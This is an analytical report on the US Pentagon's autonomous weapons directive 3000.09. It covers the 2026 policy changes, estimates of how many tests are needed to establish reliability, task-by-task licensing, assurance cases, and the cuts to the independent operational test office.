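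There is little public evidence of how strict senior reviewers are. CSIS's *DOD Is Updating Its Decade-Old Autonomous Weapons Policy, but Confusion Remains Widespread*, written before the 2023 revision, notes that no Pentagon organisation had tried to get a weapon through the review, and treats this as proof of how demanding the process is. But developers may also have avoided the review by keeping an operator in charge of selecting targets, or may have had no suitable weapon to submit.

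### The directive's status in December 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive within 90 days (by 3 September) and review it every year after that (White House, *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11*, 2026). There was still no public sign of an update in early December, so the 2023 text remains the latest published version.

The memorandum directs agencies to remove unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment, and also requires rigorous testing, evaluation, validation and verification. It gave the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies 120 days to submit standard methods for this. It also requires AI to be designed for robustness, which it defines as maintaining performance in a variety of circumstances, including outside the intended operating conditions. If the updated directive made this a test requirement, verification could take more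 work, because testers could no longer limit their list of factors to the conditions the weapon's designers had in mind.

The published directive, which the Congressional Research Service (2026) described in March as US policy, still requires that weapons allow appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force. According to Human Rights Watch's *US Military's Dangerous Slide Toward Fully Autonomous Killing* (2026), Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's January 2026 strategy for adopting AI faster "apparently removed" this requirement. The June order also casts doubt on that reading, because it tells the Pentagon to update the directive, not to replace a rule it had already dropped.

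The January strategy also affects testing because AI suppliers now have to accept "any lawful use" of their models, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If a supplier tested a model for planning routes but the military uses it to identify targets, the supplier's tests provide very little evidence about the failure rate in that use, and the military has to gather its own.

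Proposals for updating the directive differ on how much to change. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* argues for updating the definitions without overhauling them. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* wants the directive to treat a whole kill chain, the series of steps from finding a target to attacking it, as a single weapon system. This would expose failures between the parts, but testers would have more to cover, since five parts with four operating modes each have 1,024 joint modes.

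A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the pace. He asked Hegseth how the Pentagon would limit the risks of any revision that speeds up fielding, shortens testing or restricts human judgment (Gallego, 2026).

### Whether the directive requires exhaustive testing

Ilachinski's 2017 study for CNA examined the 2012 text of the directive, with its promise to "ensure" that weapons work as anticipated. Ilachinski argued that existing test practice couldn't give several of the assurances the directive requires, drawing on the 2015 working group's list of difficulties, which includes state-space explosion. The argument is strongest if the directive requires testers to check every situation a weapon might meet.

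Both the 2012 and 2023 versions of US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09 require test plans that establish reliability "to a sufficient standard consistent with the potential consequences" of an unintended engagement, meaning an attack on something the commander or operator didn't intend to hit. The 2023 glossary defines minimising failures as reducing unintended engagements to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission, so a weapon doesn't have to achieve the lowest possible risk by never firing.

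The rule about new operating states is practical if those states are modes such as driving, waiting and firing. The 2023 text defines an operating state as a variable or vector reflecting the status of the system. This could also cover every possible content of the vehicle's memory, which might bring exhaustive testing back. But the text also calls for a state transition matrix, a table that shows which operating states can follow which. If the vehicle stores its choices at ten junctions, it has about a million possible memories, and the matrix would have 1.1 trillion entries, too many for anyone to write out or review. Eight modes need only 64 entries, and a ninth adds 17, because the number of entries grows as the square of the number of modes.

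Evidence in proportion to the consequences can still be expensive. Suppose an army tolerates an average loss of $h$ per engagement from one kind of mistake, and each such mistake costs $H$. The mistake may then happen in at most $h/H$ of engagements, and showing this with 95% confidence takes about

$$n \approx \frac{3H}{h}$$

engagements without the mistake. If the army tolerates an average loss of $10, and shooting at a bird wastes $1,000 of ammunition, 300 engagements are enough. If shooting down one of the army's own drones costs $1 million, the number rises to 300,000. The burden grows in proportion to the harm and doesn't depend on the number of states. For mistakes that kill people, however, the tolerated rate may be so low that no affordable trial can support it.

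The directive makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing work on minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, but it doesn't give an acceptable rate. Until someone sets a threshold for a particular weapon, its programme manager can't calculate how many test engagements to pay for.

Adaptive enemies strengthen Ilachinski's argument because they can change the situations after the trial. The 2023 wording makes testing easier by limiting it to realistic and practicable countermeasures. If experts list 20 countermeasures, such as decoys and jamming, testers can try each one alone and every pair together in 210 trials, while testing every combination would take about a million trials. But an enemy can still invent a countermeasure that isn't on the list. Ilachinski was therefore right that testing alone can't provide every assurance in the directive, but very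 low failure rates and inventive enemies are better reasons than the number of states.

### Licensing one task at a time

Usually in acquisition, users write requirements, engineers design a system to meet them, and testers check the result. Tate and Sparrow, at the Institute for Defense Analyses, argued in 2018 that autonomy upsets this order because users may not know what they want a machine to decide until they have watched it make decisions. An army might ask for a vehicle that chooses safe routes, then discover in a trial that it avoids every bridge. The army would then need a new requirement limiting the length of detours, the engineers would have to change the route planner, and some earlier test results would no longer apply.

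The institute's researchers proposed licensing autonomous systems for one task at a time, much as armies license people. The supply vehicle might first be licensed for dry roads in daylight, and later for night driving, rain and open country. Users can revise the requirements for later tasks after seeing how the vehicle performs on earlier ones.

Licensing each task separately provides stronger evidence than a single mixed trial, but requires more test missions. Suppose five tasks each make up a fifth of the vehicle's missions, and the army wants at most one failure in 10,000. A mixed trial of 30,000 missions without a failure supports that limit for the average mission, but it includes about 6,000 missions per task, which supports a limit of 1 in 2,000 for each. Demonstrating 1 in 10,000 for every task takes 150,000 missions without a failure, though the vehicle can start useful work on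 one task after the first 30,000.

The total grows in proportion to the number of licences, so growth becomes exponential again if the army requires a separate licence for every combination of the vehicle's 12 factors. That would mean 16.8 million licences. The army also has to stop dispatchers from sending the vehicle on tasks it isn't licensed for.

Senior review already works somewhat like a licence. Under the 2023 directive, an approval covers particular algorithms, missions, environments, targets and expected enemy countermeasures. A new version needs another review if it differs substantially enough in any of these to fall outside the earlier approval. The directive doesn't define "substantially", so officials have to judge whether, for example, a weapon with a retrained network is still the one they approved.

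### Assembling the evidence

Pentagon Directive 3000.09 sets out what a programme's evidence must show. The Pentagon's 2024 manual on operational testing of AI-enabled and autonomous systems adds requirements, such as testing on data that developers haven't seen. Its 2025 guidebook on developmental testing only recommends methods, so following the guidebook isn't enough to show that a weapon meets the directive.

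For the gun that selects drones itself, the work might proceed in this order:

1. Developers isolate the code that can fire the gun and test the identification software on recordings of drones and birds.
2. Developmental testers simulate large numbers of attacks, then stage some of the doubtful cases on a range. A team playing the enemy tries to fool the gun.
3. Operational testers give the finished version to ordinary crews and measure how often it fails under realistic conditions.
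4. After fielding, the army watches for changes in the software, the surroundings and enemy tactics that call for more testing.

An assurance case combines these results into a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it and states the assumptions each step depends on. The main claim for the gun might be that it fires at the wrong thing in at most 1 of 10,000 engagements.

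| Supporting claim | Evidence | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| The gun can't fire at anything on the ground | Proof that a small monitor blocks every shot below a set angle | The angle sensor is accurate |
| The software rarely mistakes a bird or friendly drone for an attacker | Random sample of realistic encounters | The sample resembles service |
| The operator stops most mistaken attacks | Trials with ordinary crews | Crews are as alert in combat as in trials |
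| Later changes don't undermine the other claims | Regression tests and monitoring | The army notices when enemy tactics change |

Reviewers can challenge each row separately, which is the main advantage of this layout. For instance, they might point out that the monitor doesn't protect a soldier on a hill above the gun.

Having an operator who can stop the gun doesn't reduce the number of test engagements needed, unless testers stage the software's mistakes. If the software makes a mistake in 1 engagement in 100, and the operator fails to stop 1 mistake in 100, the gun fires wrongly in 1 of 10,000 engagements. Showing each rate separately would take about 300 trials. But the operator sees the world partly through the same software, so the operator's rate has to come from trials in which the software has really made a mistake. At a rate of 1 in 100, collecting 300 real mistakes takes about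 30,000 engagements, as many as testing the whole gun directly. Staging the mistakes takes far fewer, but testers then have to show that the staged mistakes are as hard to notice as real ones.

Dividing a claim among components can also increase the number of tests. Suppose the gun works correctly only if $k$ components all do, and the team tests each one separately. If the gun may fail in a share $p$ of engagements, each component can use up only $p/k$ of that. Each result also needs a higher confidence level to keep the overall confidence at 95%. The total number of tests is then

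$$\frac{k^2}{p}\,\ln\frac{k}{0.05}$$

For a limit of 1 in 10,000, one component needs about 30,000 tests, and three need 368,000 in total. The total grows slightly faster than the square of the number of components. Testing components separately can still take less time if a test of the camera software takes a second and a staged drone attack takes a day, but the team also needs evidence that the components work together.

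### Testing earlier

The Pentagon's 2015 strategy called for accumulating evidence from early research through developmental and operational testing. Under this approach, testers help write the requirements, so they can object to one like "choose a safe route" before engineers build anything. They can also ask engineers to have the software record the reasons for each decision, a feature that is much harder to add to a finished system.

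AVSI estimates that correcting a defect late costs 16 to 100 times as much as correcting it during design, which gives a rough idea of the savings from finding defects earlier. Suppose a team has 2,000 defects, and each takes an hour to correct during design or 16 hours later. If the team finds a fifth of them during design, the corrections take 26,000 hours in total. If it finds half, they take 17,000 hours, a saving of 35%. If each late correction takes 100 hours, the saving is 37%. The hours saved are proportional to the number of defects found during design, so finding more of them early reduces the total correction time but doesn't change how that time increases as the software grows.

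Testers can use early results to choose what to test later and as evidence about components that have stayed the same. These results can't replace the final trial, because they come from versions that the engineers have since changed.

Ten years after the strategy, Pentagon policy still didn't consistently require early testing. In December 2025, the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, made 13 recommendations on test policy, including involving testers in acquisition strategies, testing in repeated rounds with digital twins, and getting continuous feedback from users. The Pentagon accepted seven, partly accepted five and rejected one. In August 2026, members of both Armed Services Committees wrote in a letter that the Pentagon and the services had not yet addressed any of the 13 (U.S. Senate, 2026).

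### Cuts to the operational test office

Congress created the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation in 1983 to check weapons independently of the services that buy them. On 27 May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth cut the office to 30 civilians and 15 military staff and ended its contractor support. The order, the Department of Defense's *Reorganization of the Office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation* (2025), justifies the cuts by stating that redundant and non-essential functions were slowing weapons delivery. It predicts savings of more than $300 million a year, citing an internal review but giving no analysis.

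A year later, GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) found that the changes had streamlined some processes but reduced the office's capacity for oversight. The U.S. Senate letter quotes the main figures from GAO's audit. The last row of this table follows from the other two rows.

| | Before | After |
|---|---:|---:|
| Authorised civilian positions | 126 | 30 |
| Programmes on the oversight list | 265 | 173 |
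| Programmes per civilian position | 2.1 | 5.8 |

If each civilian works 1,700 hours a year, the time available per programme fell from about 810 hours to 295, or to about 440 if the 15 remaining military staff are included. Reviewing drives that cover all six-way combinations of the supply vehicle's factors takes at least 683 hours. The old office could just have managed that, but the new one can't. Real oversight involves much more than watching drives, so the comparison shows only the scale of the cut.

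GAO found that staff had taken on programmes in areas of warfare they didn't know well. The office also lost access for about two months to the central store of test data, which the Institute for Defense Analyses had managed under contract. Military Times' *Pentagon's push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026) reports that in May 2026 the office still had not sent Congress an overdue report on the effects of the reorganisation, which it was required to provide.

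### Faster routes and a single manager

Many new weapons now go through the middle tier of acquisition, a faster route for prototypes and rapid fielding. Directive 3000.09 applies on every route, and its definition of fielding includes the middle tier and prototypes. In February 2026, however, the independent test office's oversight list included only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier efforts, about 14%. An autonomous weapon not on the list still has to meet the directive's testing standard, but the office may never check whether it does. GAO raised the concern that the services might be using such routes to avoid operational testing, and asked Congress to consider explicitly including the middle tier in the office's legal authority.

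In October 2026, Hegseth issued a separate directive on weapons that shoot down drones, and he issued a corrected version in November. *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the guidance aims to reform the lengthy approval processes for buying and fielding these weapons. The gun on the supply vehicle is a weapon of this kind.

Another order put most uncrewed systems under one manager. The Department of War's *Establishment of the Direct Reporting Portfolio Manager for Unmanned Systems* (2026), dated 29 June, covers small drones, uncrewed boats, ground vehicles and the software that controls them, but leaves out the largest existing acquisition programmes. The manager reports directly to the deputy secretary and has authority to:

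- decide whether a programme moves to its next stage
- set safety certification standards
- oversee operational testing
- decide when a system is ready for mass production
- halt the fielding of any system, as far as the law allows.

This manager oversees the unarmed supply vehicle even though Directive 3000.09 does not cover it, so these certification standards may determine how much testing it gets. A single manager can stop different offices from demanding the same test twice, and can move testing earlier without negotiating with a separate buyer. But the order also makes the manager responsible for delivering systems quickly, and tells Pentagon offices that "speed of execution is paramount". A manager under pressure to deliver on time has a reason to set an easier standard or accept a weaker trial.

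The order leaves in place the operational test office's legal duties and the directive's senior review, but it shifts the balance of resources toward the new manager. The manager's posts are exempt from hiring freezes and staff cuts, while the independent test office has lost three-quarters of its civilian positions.

The Pentagon is also preparing to use more of these systems. In the autumn of 2026, Hegseth proposed a command dedicated to autonomous warfare. Vincent (2026) describes the plans for it in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*.

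### Lives lost to delay and to hidden defects

The argument for acquiring weapons faster is that soldiers die while they wait for them. Testifying for the Pentagon, West told the Senate Armed Services Committee that small one-way attack drones now cause most casualties in Ukraine and that adversaries are scaling up their drone forces at an alarming rate. According to the Department of War order, adversaries together produce millions of uncrewed systems a year, while the United States has been slow to field them. In *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military's counter-drone pursuits* (Vincent, 2026), a spokesperson for the counter-drone task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat".

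This is good evidence that drones are dangerous and that delay does harm, but it doesn't show how much of the delay comes from independent testing rather than contracts, budgets or production. None of these officials says how much time cutting the test office would save.

Defenders of independent testing also argue more from risk than from measured harm. According to the U.S. Senate letter, Congress set up the test office after scandals over the M16 rifle, which malfunctioned in Vietnam, and the Sergeant York anti-aircraft gun, which failed tests. These cases show that the services' own testing could leave serious problems unfixed. GAO warns that the recent cuts raise the risk that troops will receive weapons with "undocumented shortfalls", and Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026) quotes its finding that the cuts limit the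 depth and breadth of oversight. GAO's warning is a reasonable inference from the workload, but nobody has yet published a count of defects that the smaller office missed.

Whether delaying an autonomous system for testing saves lives depends on how likely the system is to be faulty. Suppose 100 driven supply trucks each make one trip a day, and enemy attacks kill one driver per 5,000 trips. If the trucks stay in use during a 300-day trial of their driverless replacement, six drivers die. Suppose also that the replacement either works safely or has a fault that kills one person per 1,000 trips. If the army fields it at once and takes 300 days to notice the fault, the fault kills 30 people. Skipping the trial therefore leads to fewer deaths on average only if the chance of a fault is below 20%.

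If the army notices the fault after 30 days and goes back to driven trucks, three people die from the fault and about five drivers die over the remaining 270 days. In that case, fielding at once is better unless the chance of a fault is above about 71%. The case for speed is much stronger when the army can quickly detect a fault and withdraw the system. It is weaker for a weapon that is rarely used in peacetime, because a fault may stay hidden until a war, when an enemy can exploit it across the whole fleet.

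Detecting faults also depends on someone recording them and reporting them to people who can act. The test office used to publish an unclassified annual report on the problems it found in major weapons. According to the U.S. Senate letter, the Pentagon had removed all of these reports from the office's website by 31 July 2026.
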